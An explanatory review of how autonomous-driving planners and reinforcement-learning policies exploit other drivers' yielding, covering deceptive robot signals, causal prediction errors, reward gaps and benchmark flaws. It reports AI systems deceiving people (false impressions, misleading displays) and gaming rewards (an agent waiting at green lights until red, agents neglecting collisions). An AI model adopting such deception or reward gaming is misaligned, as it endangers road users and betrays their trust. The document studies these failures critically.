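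A fully rational person, who considers that the robot may be creating an impression, is harder to fool. If that person already has good reason to believe that carrying is easy for the robot, the trick fails and the robot carries all four plates. The trick still works on a trusting person with the same prior information. Losey and Sadigh suggest that assistive robots might use such influence to encourage people to do more for themselves. They also conclude that a robot whose objective differs from the person's can exploit the person's trust.

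A car that could easily slow down might accelerate towards a merge so that the driver in the next lane believes it will not stop. That driver would then yield partly because of the car's actual position and partly because of this false belief.

### Displays that mislead

Some autonomous vehicles may use lights, text or projections to signal their planned actions to other road users. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, examined whether such a display should ever be false. They use "benevolent deception" to mean deliberately giving someone a false belief to benefit that person or both parties.

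Liu and colleagues modelled an encounter between an automated vehicle going straight on and a human driver who wants to turn left across its path. The vehicle chooses whether to signal, whether to do so before the driver acts, and whether the signal is true. They treated this as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message and the other decides how to respond, and fitted the payoffs to recordings of real traffic. Unlike the car of Sadigh and colleagues, this vehicle aims to maximise the total safety and comfort of both parties.

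Successful deception improved safety in 40 of 484 cases (8.3%). In 28 of these, the vehicle's goal was for the turning driver to wait, and in the other 12 it was for the driver to go first. A driving experiment in virtual reality supported the finding. However, when participants had little trust in the display, using it made the interaction less efficient.

These deceptions would not normally count as exploitation. A vehicle going straight on usually has priority over one turning across it, so a turning driver who waits gives up nothing they were entitled to. The same false signal from a car without priority could be exploitation. The argument for deception is also narrow, since it improved safety in fewer than one case in ten, and frequent use could destroy the trust it relies on.

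### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent planners replace the single reward-maximising driver with neural networks trained to forecast traffic. Some use ego-conditioned prediction, which forecasts what other road users will do given a particular plan for the ego vehicle. The planner proposes several plans, gets a forecast for each and compares the results. The forecasts may reflect what usually accompanies a manoeuvre in recorded traffic, which can differ from what the manoeuvre would cause.

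Three of these planners differ in how they predict reactions but score the outcomes in similar ways.

| Planner | How it predicts reactions | What it tries to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian best-response planner (2025) | Each vehicle repeatedly adjusts to the others' likely paths | The ego vehicle's distance from others, progress and comfort |
| Active path-integral planner (2026) | Several possible reactions to sampled ego plans | Route following, speed and collision risk |
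| INTERACT (2026) | One predicted reaction for each broad manoeuvre | Progress, comfort, collision avoidance, time to collision and staying on the correct part of the road |

None of them penalizes other people's braking or delay. They treat other road users only as things to avoid hitting, so a driver who brakes hard enough to prevent any danger adds no penalty.

**The Bayesian best-response planner.** Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start with 128 possible plans for the ego vehicle and five possible paths for each nearby road user. Every path has a weight, which the planner updates over ten rounds:

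new weight = old weight × e^(cR).

R is the reward a vehicle gets for taking the path. If a driver's current path would probably lead to a collision with the ego vehicle, the planner gives that path less weight and a path that involves braking more. The planner sets c according to how well its revised forecasts have matched the driver's movements, so it relies less on expected cooperation when a driver has not behaved as predicted. Other drivers' rewards affect what the planner expects them to do but do not count towards the ego vehicle's reward.

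The team tested the planner in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator built from real driving logs, and in interPlan, a set of harder hand-made scenarios. On interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, with other cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, one version of the planner scored 84.53 out of 100, while a widely used rule-based planner scored 61.55. Predicting reactions accounted for little of that difference. The component that generated the candidate plans scored 84.07 on its own while assuming that other vehicles would hold their speed. Unlike the rule-based planner, it could propose lane changes.

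Interaction made a larger difference when a learned model of human driving controlled the other cars. The best-response planner scored 70.03 in that setting, compared with 63.40 for the component that generated its plans.

The team also replaced its predictor, which forecasts each road user separately, with one that forecasts everyone's movements together. The score on the main interPlan test fell from 55.59 to 49.37. According to Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, the joint forecast fixed how the vehicles would interact, even where another outcome "best serves the ego's objective". Separate forecasts let the planner choose that outcome. In a merge, it could therefore favour the outcome in which the other driver gives way.

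The active path-integral planner of Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), described in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, samples many small variations on its current plan and forecasts several possible reactions to them. It then averages the variations, giving most weight to those that score best. The planner probes other drivers without a separate reward for information, because an assertive move that makes a driver's response clearer can lower the predicted collision risk and so improve the plan's score.

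Mustafa and colleagues compared this planner with four simpler versions, three of which also used the ego vehicle's plan when forecasting. The simulated drivers ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Result | Active planner | Forecast ignores ego plan | Simpler ego-conditioned versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completed merges into an adjacent lane | 75% | 37.5% | 56–63% |
| Collisions when joining from a slip road | 0% | 10% | 15–25% |
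| Collisions when turning left | 0% | 5% | 5–10% |
| Deadlocks when turning left | 5% | 15% | 10–30% |

The slip-road results show the danger of the leader-follower assumption. The simpler ego-conditioned versions overestimated how likely an approaching car was to yield, so they crashed more often than the planner that assumed no reaction. The active planner avoided this by considering several possible reactions and waiting when the driver did not seem willing to yield.

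The tests included only 20 runs per scenario. A planner that crashed in one merge out of ten would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 merges without a collision. The adjacent-lane percentages also do not match whole numbers of merges out of 20, although they would fit 16 runs.

The active planner finished its adjacent-lane merges an average of 5.9 m from the target vehicle, compared with 9.2 m for the planner whose forecast ignored the ego vehicle's plan. In slip-road merges, the distances were 7.0 m and 14.8 m. The published measures do not include how hard the other cars braked, so it is unclear how much of the quicker progress depended on their braking. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* notes that researchers tend to report measures centred on the automated vehicle, such as its speed and acceleration.

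**INTERACT.** Distelzweig, Look and colleagues assume that drivers respond more to the general intention behind a manoeuvre than to its exact path. Their planner selects five varied manoeuvres, such as an early or late lane change, and forecasts one reaction to each. It then refines each manoeuvre while keeping the forecast fixed, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.

That penalty matters because a driver who would make room for a gentle merge may not make room for a sharper one. Without it, the optimiser relied on reactions that had been predicted for a different manoeuvre. Removing the penalty increased the planner's progress by 4.0 points on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, but lowered its score for keeping a safe time to collision by 6.3 points there and by 6.7 in the lane-change scenarios.

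With the penalty in place, INTERACT scored 89.07 on the 30 lane-change scenarios. When the forecasts ignored the ego vehicle's plan, the score fell by 4.36 points. All of the loss came from slower progress, and the scores for at-fault collisions and time to collision stayed the same. On the difficult nuPlan scenarios, ignoring the plan made almost no difference to the overall score.

### The case for influencing other drivers

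Research on these methods treats influencing others as a normal part of sharing a road. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) argues that treating people as moving obstacles is physically safe but makes a car defensive and hard to read. A car that keeps its distance until it finds a large enough gap gives others little sign that it wants to merge. Inching forward shows its intention and gives them a chance to respond. Mustafa and colleagues similarly say that human drivers often edge forward to find out whether somebody will let them in.

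The four-way stop is the best example of influence that helps both sides, because neither driver gets through if both hesitate. By reversing slightly, the car makes it safer for the other driver to go and effectively signals that it is yielding. Nobody programmed reversing as a signal; the planner found it because the movement changed what the other driver was likely to do.

Probing can help the other driver too. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the car slowed down and moved aside to test whether a driver beside it intended to change lanes. This allowed the driver to merge sooner, although the car had no reward for helping. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the actions that result from this kind of planning as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

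These examples justify planning for other drivers' reactions, but not seeking every possible reaction. At the four-way stop, the car offers the other driver the first turn, whereas in a forced merge it takes another driver's place in the lane. Both movements communicate clearly, which may well prevent a crash in the merge, but the driver behind still has to brake and gets nothing in return.

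## Prediction errors that make yielding look certain

A planner can also rely on yielding by mistake. In recorded traffic, drivers mostly pull out when the other person is already letting them in, so a model trained on the recordings learns to associate pulling out with yielding. When a planner uses the model to evaluate pulling out, the model predicts that others will yield, even if they don't intend to.

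### Seeing and doing

To see how large the error can be, suppose there are 1,000 encounters in which a driver waits at a side road while another car approaches. In 300 of them, the approaching driver has already decided to make room and shows it by nodding or slowing slightly. Most of the waiting drivers notice and pull out. In the other 700, few waiting drivers pull out, and when they do, only one approaching driver in five yields.

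| Approaching driver | Encounters | Waiting driver pulls out | Yields in the recordings | Yields if a car pulls out every time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Has decided to make room | 300 | 270 | 270 | 300 |
| Has not | 700 | 35 | 7 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 305 | 277 (91% of 305) | 440 (44% of 1,000) |

A model that cannot detect the nods learns that 91% of drivers yield when someone pulls out. If a planner relied on this figure and pulled out every time, only 44% of drivers would yield.

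The first figure is a conditional probability, P(yield | go). It is the share of yields among the cases in which somebody was seen to go. The second is a probability under intervention, P(yield | do(go)), where "do" means that the car goes regardless of what the other driver has decided. If z stands for that decision, then

P(yield | go) = Σ P(yield | go, z) × P(z | go)

P(yield | do(go)) = Σ P(yield | go, z) × P(z),

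where Σ adds up the results for both values of z. The only difference is the last factor. The conditional probability uses the mix of drivers among recorded pull-outs, where 270 out of 305 had decided to make room. The probability under intervention uses the mix in traffic as a whole, which is 300 out of 1,000. A planner needs the second, because choosing to go does not change what the approaching driver had already decided.

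*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an extreme case. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. If the model then chooses a box without knowing where the prize is, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it chooses, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The true chance is one half.

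### Two cars heading for the same point

The error can arise without any hidden signals if a model uses the ego vehicle's whole plan at once. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated human driver and a robot car whose paths cross. Both start 15 m from the crossing point, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. Whichever car would arrive sooner at its current speed has priority, and the other treats the crossing point as something to stop for. The human follows the Intelligent Driver Model with random variation in acceleration.

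The human has priority at first because they are 1.9 s from the crossing point, while the robot is 3 s away. The robot then accelerates at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s. It covers 7.5 m in the first second and the remaining 7.5 m in another 0.75 s, so it arrives 0.125 s before a human who holds 8 m/s. The robot gains priority only 0.75 s after it starts accelerating, when the human is 9 m from the crossing point. The human would then have to brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop short of it, or at 6.4 m/s² if they start braking half a second later.

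Tang and colleagues compared two forecasts of the human's movement over the next 2 seconds. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carries out the plan in simulation, the human sometimes fails to yield, and even a human who yields starts braking much later than in the conditional forecast.

Both forecasts can use the same simulated runs, with the robot following its plan. The forecast under intervention counts every run equally. The conditional forecast gives each run a weight,

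weight = p(r₁ | past) × p(r₂ | past) × …,

where each factor is the probability that an ordinary driver in the robot's place would have made the robot's next move. After one second, the robot is 7.5 m from the crossing point and doing 10 m/s. Without priority, an ordinary driver there would brake at about 10 m/s² under the model's formula, so carrying on at 10 m/s would be very unlikely. With priority, it would be normal. Almost all the weight therefore goes to runs in which the human happened to slow down early.

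In effect, the conditional forecast describes a human who knows the robot's plan in advance. The example shows how the error arises but not how large it is on real roads. The random variation in acceleration has a standard deviation of 4 m/s², four times the simulated drivers' maximum acceleration without it.

### A test for reacting too early

If two plans are the same for the first 2 seconds, a model should forecast the same reactions during those seconds, because nobody can respond to something that has not happened yet. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls this condition causal consistency. Tang and colleagues devised a way to measure violations using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it.

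1. Split the robot's recorded movement over the next 6 seconds into three 2-second segments.
2. Forecast another road user's first 2 seconds with every combination of real segments, replacing the missing ones with samples from a separate prediction model.
3. Calculate how much each segment improves the forecast on average:

   φᵢ = Σ [ν(S and i) − ν(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)].

Here ν(S) is the accuracy when the segments in S are real, n is the number of segments, and C is the number of possible sets of the same size as S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out segment i. With three segments, adding one to the empty set or to both of the others has a weight of 1/3, and adding it to either one of the others has a weight of 1/6. The first segment may receive credit, but the second and third should receive almost none.

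The team applied the test to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts movement, using the nuScenes dataset of city driving. The network used a summary of the entire plan in its initial estimate of how another road user would behave. The team also tested a version that blocked the summary from reaching that estimate. The table gives the average reduction in position error, in metres.

| Version | Credit for 0–2 s | Credit for 2–4 s | Credit for 4–6 s |
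|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.0148 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 |
| Connection blocked | 0.0053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original, 39% of the credit came from parts of the plan that the other road user could not yet have seen. On the other two accuracy measures, the share was 41% and 37%. The absolute effect was less than a centimetre on average, but it varied widely between scenes. Tang and colleagues point out that highly interactive situations are a small part of real traffic, so an average may hide larger errors in merges. They also say the consequences for driving would be hard to measure without online testing.

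### Why the flawed model scores better

Offline tests give a model the ego driver's recorded path and compare its forecast with what the other road users did. The recorded driver was responding to those road users, so the later part of the path contains clues about their behaviour. If the driver ended up on the far side of a junction, someone probably made room. A model that uses this clue will be more accurate on recordings, but a planned path lacks it because nobody has reacted yet.

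Access to the ego vehicle's future improved one probability-based score for Trajectron++ by 13.4%, but by only 4.8% with the faulty connection blocked. The errors in predicted position were almost the same in both versions, so how much better the flawed model looks depends on the measure.

Waymo researchers found the same pattern in *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023). They compared a model given the ego vehicle's future movements one step at a time with a version given all of them in advance. Compared with a forecast made without those movements, the first improved the main accuracy score by 3.7% and the second by 8.2%. The researchers attributed the extra accuracy largely to predictions that would be nonsensical as reactions.

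One example is an autonomous vehicle stopped behind another car. In recorded driving, the car behind usually moves forward because the one in front has already done so. A prediction model given the autonomous vehicle's full plan may therefore predict that the front car will move if the autonomous vehicle does. The planner would then rate driving forward as safe, and the vehicle would hit the car in front.

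Tang and colleagues warn that models such as the one in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) could make this mistake. That model forecasts a whole trajectory at once, given another vehicle's future movement. They suggest that benchmarks should exclude models that give the later segments too much credit before comparing accuracy. They also recommend detecting plans that differ too much from the training data, since a planner might otherwise choose a manoeuvre because the forecast for it is wrong.

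### How far step-by-step prediction helps

Several recent models generate traffic in short steps, basing each road user's next movement on what everyone has done so far. To test a plan, the software replaces the ego vehicle's predicted movement with the planned one at every step and generates the other road users' responses.

The INTERACT planner does this with a prediction model called SMART. Distelzweig and colleagues call the procedure "exact conditioning", but true conditioning would also need the weights from the crossing example. Without them, the procedure gives the model's distribution under intervention, which is what a planner needs. The procedure also prevents the model's prediction at each moment from depending on later parts of the plan.

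Not every new model works this way. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model, which generates video of what might happen after a given action. It predicts 4.8 seconds of other road users' movement from the ego vehicle's complete plan, and the published design includes nothing to stop the end of the plan from affecting the first predicted positions.

The results do not rule out this error. Part of the evaluation compares the model with recorded traffic, which has the bias described above. When the team changed the ego vehicle's path, people preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 96% of 623 comparisons with other models. Its estimated collision rate on Waymo data was 0.26%, against 0.47% for the next best model. But a yield can look plausible even if a real driver would not have made it, and a model in which everyone always yields would also produce few collisions.

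Step-by-step prediction does not solve the problem of signals missing from the data. In the side-road example, a model could predict the approaching driver's response only after the waiting car pulls out, but it would still learn the 91% figure if its data left out the nods. Seff and colleagues do not claim that their model captures cause and effect, because recordings may omit things that influenced both drivers. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. For a car, that could mean detecting gestures and slight changes in speed.

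Other causal methods may not help either. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes one that estimates the bias caused by the surroundings by giving the model artificial motion, then subtracts it from the forecast. But the method still trains the corrected forecast to match the recording, so it would not remove the effect of an unseen nod.

An experiment could measure the true rate of yielding by having a car pull out at random, whatever the other driver was doing. Tang and colleagues consider such real-world experiments expensive and dangerous. The experiment would also force other drivers to brake solely for the sake of the measurement.

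*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies a version of the question that researchers can check in simulation. It covers only about the first second after the ego vehicle changes its action, when other road users have had little time to react. This avoids having to guess their reactions but leaves out most of any yielding that follows.

Driving recordings contain very few collisions, so most of the dangerous situations that models learn from ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models on 100 real crashes. Half a second before impact, the existing models Vista and GEM predicted a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. A model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving did so in 86%. It also predicted a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from the same accident collection.

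The models missed crashes most often by making the ego vehicle depart from its specified path, rather than by showing the other road user yielding. In some cases, they changed the other road user's movement or made that road user vanish. In one rear-end crash, GEM showed the car in front accelerating away. *ReSim* (2025) reports a similar bias towards safe outcomes and adds dangerous driving from a simulator to the training data.

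Even with an accurate forecast, a planner can be overconfident if it chooses actions by their best possible outcome. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. One has an equal chance of scoring 10 or −10, and the other has an equal chance of scoring 6 or 4. The first averages 0 and the second averages 5, but a search for the highest-scoring future picks the first. In traffic, such a search could choose to merge because the other driver brakes in one of the predicted futures. Villaflor and colleagues instead separate the vehicle's choices from other people's responses and favour plans that still work if those responses are unhelpful.

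In the slip-road tests by Mustafa and colleagues, step-by-step prediction alone did not prevent crashes. All the planners used SMART's forecasts, but the simpler ego-conditioned versions crashed because they overestimated how much other vehicles would cooperate. The full planner, which did not crash, also updated the probabilities of different reactions as it simulated each encounter. The tests cannot show how much error remained in SMART's forecasts, because the simpler planners also differed in how they used those forecasts.

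Step-by-step generation stops predicted drivers from reacting to a plan too early, but it doesn't fix the errors caused by hidden signals and by crashes missing from the data. It also doesn't stop a planner from relying on the most favourable response. Tests on recordings and in simulation cannot establish how often real drivers would refuse to yield when these models predict that they will yield.

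### When the forecast is right

A planner that relies on a false forecast of yielding endangers its own passengers as well as other people. Even an objective that covers only the planner's own vehicle penalises collisions, so a more accurate forecast would favour waiting. Exploitation can occur even when the forecast is correct, because the objective leaves out the effect of braking on the other driver. Better prediction can increase exploitation by identifying more people who can be made to yield.

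If a car pulled out in all 1,000 side-road encounters, 560 approaching drivers would not yield. The 91% forecast hides these failures. Another 140 would brake although they had not decided to make room. These would be forced yields if the drivers had priority and their only alternatives were to crash or swerve. A perfect forecast would keep a selfish planner from pulling out in front of the 560, but it would also identify the 140 as drivers it could safely pull out in front of.

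## Training and scoring against simulated traffic that yields too readily

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to rely on other drivers yielding without predicting what they will do. If the simulated drivers around it brake for whatever enters their lane, the policy is rewarded for cutting in and learns to do it regularly. A benchmark that uses the same simulated drivers may then score this as good driving. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because these simulated drivers yield too readily in some situations and too little in others.

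### How trial and error finds the habit

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a small neural network, also called CaRL, that chooses a vehicle's steering and acceleration ten times a second. Its reward at each step is

reward = R × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where R is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. The factors cover driving outside the permitted lanes, straying from the lane's centre, speeding, jerky movement and coming within a second of a collision. A collision ends the run, so the vehicle loses everything it could still have earned, and T takes off 1 more point. No term covers another driver's braking or delay.

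With a reward like this, training can produce cut-ins as follows:

1. The network gives each action a probability and picks at random, so its driving varies. Now and then it moves into the next lane just ahead of another car.
2. The simulated driver of that car follows the IDM. In the nuPlan simulator, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning*, each IDM car looks for the nearest object in the strip of road it is about to use. Once the ego vehicle overlaps that strip, the IDM car brakes.
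3. Nobody crashes, and the ego vehicle completes more of its route than it would have by waiting.
4. The learning algorithm compares the total reward with what it expected from that situation, and makes actions that beat the expectation slightly more likely.
5. The process repeats. CaRL's main nuPlan training took 500 million steps, or about 14,000 hours of simulated driving.

Training also encourages the vehicle to hurry. The reward has no term for arriving sooner, but the algorithm discounts each point by 1% for every step of delay. A point earned 3 seconds (30 steps) later is therefore worth 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of a point earned now.

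In an invented example, the ego vehicle is standing at a junction, and the rest of its route is worth 10 points from the moment it sets off. Waiting 3 seconds for an approaching car to pass is worth 7.4 points. Going at once is worth 10 points if the approaching driver yields and −1 if the cars collide.

| Approaching drivers who yield | Expected reward for going | Reward for waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|
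| 100% | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 76% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| 44% | 3.8 | 7.4 |

Pulling out benefits a vehicle if more than about 76% of drivers yield. In the earlier side-road example, only 44% would yield to a car that pulled out every time, so even a selfish vehicle should wait. A policy trained only among drivers who always yield cannot learn this.

CaRL's training was less one-sided because Jaeger and colleagues used IDM drivers in only half of the nuPlan runs, chosen at random. In the other half, other vehicles replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so a cut-in that needed the driver behind to brake ended in a crash. If the simulated drivers in the example yielded half the time, waiting would be the better choice. But a network might learn to tell the two kinds of traffic apart, since IDM cars keep to the centre line of their lane and recorded cars do not.

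Replayed traffic has the opposite fault because it cannot react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle stops where the human driver kept going, a car may hit it from behind, which teaches the policy not to wait. Jaeger and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring collisions while the ego vehicle was stationary.

### Gaps in the reward

CaRL penalises near-collisions, which might seem to protect the driver behind. It projects every vehicle forward at its current speed for one second and halves the reward if the ego vehicle would overlap another. In nuPlan, once triggered, the penalty lasts for the rest of the run.

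In the earlier merge, the ego vehicle moves in 10 m ahead of a follower who is closing at 8 m/s. Contact is 1.25 seconds away, so the merge itself does not trigger the penalty. What happens next depends on how hard the follower brakes:

- At 3.2 m/s², the least that avoids contact, the projected time to contact falls below one second after half a second, and the penalty applies.
- At 6.4 m/s² or more, the projected time never falls below 1.25 seconds, and the ego vehicle keeps its full reward.

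The ego vehicle does better when the follower brakes twice as hard. It would avoid the penalty with IDM drivers, whose formula makes them brake extremely hard in this situation, but not with a real driver who took a second to react.

Reinforcement learning agents have exploited other gaps of this kind. Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, an older driving agent that is rewarded for keeping to an ideal speed. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Some versions of the agent learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again.

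CaRL drove too aggressively at one stage. A nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, and a vehicle that finished its route early could earn no more points, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents pursued short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. They therefore gave 60 of the 100 points for staying in the run until the end. This discourages crashes, but it still doesn't penalise a cut-in that succeeds because the other driver brakes.

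### How a benchmark can reward cutting in

nuPlan is also a widely used benchmark. Its closed-loop score multiplies a set of pass-or-fail conditions by a weighted average. An at-fault collision with a vehicle or person reduces the score to zero, as does leaving the drivable area or making hardly any progress. The average has four parts:

| Part of the score | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
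| Time to collision | 5 | Whether the ego vehicle keeps enough time before a possible crash |
| Progress | 5 | Distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver in the recording |
| Speed limit | 4 | How far and for how long the ego vehicle exceeds it |
| Comfort | 2 | Comfort of the ego vehicle's own passengers |

A planner that waits for a gap and covers 80% of the human driver's distance scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 94 out of 100, if everything else is perfect. A planner that cuts in and keeps up with the human scores 100, whether the driver behind lifts off the accelerator or brakes hard.

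When assigning fault, Karnchanachari and colleagues count a collision with a car in the next lane against the ego vehicle if it is changing lanes at the time, but they do not count rear-end collisions against it. If the ego vehicle completes its lane change just before the follower hits it, the collision may not affect the score at all. The time-to-collision measure also leaves out vehicles behind the ego vehicle.

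These rules are reasonable because a replayed car cannot brake, so blaming the ego vehicle for every rear-end collision would punish planners for a fault in the simulation. The benchmark also does not favour assertive driving overall. A planner earns nothing extra for making more progress than the human driver, and Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded that their measures reward conservative driving. Planners have an incentive to cut in mainly where waiting would leave them behind the human driver.

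### Testing planners in less passive traffic

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much nuPlan scores depend on IDM drivers. The study replaced those drivers with SMART, the traffic model that INTERACT uses for its forecasts, after training SMART on nuPlan recordings. Over 8 seconds, SMART cars were on average 0.75 m from the real cars' paths, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars.

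The team ran 14 entries, one of which replayed the human driver's recorded path. Val14 is a set of ordinary driving scenarios. Test14-hard contains the scenarios on which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored worst.

| Type of planner | Number tested | Average change on Val14 | Average change on Test14-hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained by imitation | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid of learning and rules | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
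| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Trained by reinforcement (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Almost every score fell, so IDM traffic had made the planners look better than they did among more realistic drivers. On Val14, time to collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions worsened most, and all of these depend on what other drivers do. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the higher IDM scores partly to simulated drivers who leave large gaps and yield early.

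CaRL, the only planner in the comparison trained with reinforcement learning, lost just 3 points on each set and still came first on both. Its scores would probably have fallen further if it had learned to depend heavily on IDM drivers. However, ordinary scenarios may not reveal that dependence, since many do not require anyone to give way.

Scores changed most in 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, ten at each of three traffic densities. The table shows five of the planners, with the IDM score first and the SMART score second.

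| Planner | Training | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | None (rule-based) | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 16 → 30 | 47 → 47 | 28 → 37 |

CaRL's drop from 66 to 29 in dense traffic is what we would expect if the policy had learned to merge in front of drivers who always brake. Hagedorn and colleagues describe the drop as a sign of sensitivity to the traffic used in training. But several other explanations are possible.

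Many of the lane changes in dense traffic were infeasible among SMART drivers because the gaps closed, so a planner could fail just by attempting one. PDM-Closed's score dropped less, and rule-based planners tended to fail less severely, for example by staying in their lane. PlanCNN's score dropped even more than CaRL's, although PlanCNN learned from recordings and never trained against IDM drivers, so such training cannot explain its drop. The sample is also very small. With ten scenarios at each density, a drop of 37 points could come from only four of them.

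The improvements in the table arise because SMART drivers sometimes make room for a car that is trying to merge, while IDM drivers ignore the next lane and make none. On Val14, scores for lane changes and turns fell less than elsewhere or even rose. IDM traffic therefore helps a planner that forces its way in but hinders one that signals and waits for room. The overall change in a planner's score combines these effects with plain incompetence, so it does not measure exploitation.

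### When realistic traffic raises the scores

A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) reported a nearly opposite result. It replaced IDM drivers with a diffusion model, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Most planners trained by imitation then scored higher, and the rule-based ones scored lower. Both papers used Test14-hard, so their results are directly comparable.

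| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues: IDM → SMART | Peng and colleagues: IDM → diffusion model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replay of the human's path | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |

The two groups report scores within about a point of each other with IDM traffic, but with learned traffic they disagree on whether the imitation-trained planners improve. A planner's score can evidently differ greatly between two traffic models that both imitate real drivers well.

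Part of the reason may be that only some vehicles react. Peng and colleagues ranked vehicles by their distance from the ego vehicle and by differences in speed and direction. The diffusion model controlled only the highest-ranked vehicles, and the rest replayed their recorded movements. This should favour any planner that drives much as the human did, because the replayed vehicles still move as they did around the human. The 17-point rise for replaying the human's own path is consistent with this.

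Peng and colleagues also give an example of IDM drivers yielding too little. At a junction, an IDM car always took right of way because it did not treat the ego vehicle as something to respond to, while a car controlled by the diffusion model let the ego vehicle through. When the Diffusion Planner drove the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle was involved in collisions in 2.33% of cases if IDM controlled the traffic and 1.45% if the diffusion model did. If IDM drivers were simply too accommodating, the collision rate should have been lower with IDM traffic.

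PDM-Closed's 8-point fall suggests that it had benefited from IDM traffic, but it could have done so without cutting in front of other cars. It plans its own speed with the IDM formula, and driving may be easier among cars that follow the same rules. Karnchanachari and colleagues warned of this advantage when they compared nuPlan's first planners. The nuPlan-R comparison did not include CaRL, so it provides no second test of CaRL's performance in dense traffic.

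### Scores tied to one human's drive

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (July 2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues propose another reason for these shifts. They argue that some measures score a planner on its similarity to one recorded drive instead of on how well it drives. As simulated traffic becomes more reactive, the recorded drive becomes harder to follow, and the planner loses points even for sensible departures from it.

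They tested the argument on their own planner in 150 scenes from Waymo recordings, using a list of 25 driving rules. Two of the rules measure how closely a vehicle follows the human driver's recorded path, so replaying that path scores 100% on both by definition.

| Rules | Planner's score relative to replaying the human's path |
|---|---:|
| 2 rules tied to the recording | −10.1 points |
| 16 safety and legal rules | −0.04 points |

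When scored on all 25 rules, the planner did worse than the human's path in 44 scenes and better in 32. The result reversed when only the 16 safety and legal rules were counted, with the planner doing worse in 30 scenes and better in 34.

The experiment supports the general criticism, but Hajieghrary and colleagues used only IDM traffic and did not test the nuPlan planners, so their claim to explain part of the earlier shifts is an inference. It has some basis, since nuPlan measures progress against the human driver's. But nuPlan's closed-loop score does not penalise distance from the recorded path, and two of the measures that fell most in Hagedorn and colleagues' tests, time to collision and at-fault collisions, do not use the recording. The proposed mechanism also fits only one of the two studies, because replaying the human's path scored lower with SMART drivers, as expected, but much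 higher in nuPlan-R.

### Abrupt lane changes by trained agents

Individual runs are more direct evidence of cutting in than changes in average scores, which cannot show whether an agent does it. Hagedorn and colleagues illustrate a run in which CaRL had to cross several lanes of dense traffic to stay on its route. Among SMART drivers, it suddenly changed lanes inside a junction, surprising another driver and colliding with their vehicle. CaRL therefore sometimes attempts lane changes that other drivers do not accommodate, but a single run cannot establish how often, or whether training among IDM drivers was the cause.

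The driving agent Roach made a similar manoeuvre because it had learned to follow a set path, rather than to count on other drivers braking. A route-finding program gives it a path that changes lanes at fixed points, and training ends a run if the agent strays 3.5 m from the chosen lane. In the runs that Jaeger and colleagues describe, it often changed lanes at those points without stopping for other vehicles, and crashed.

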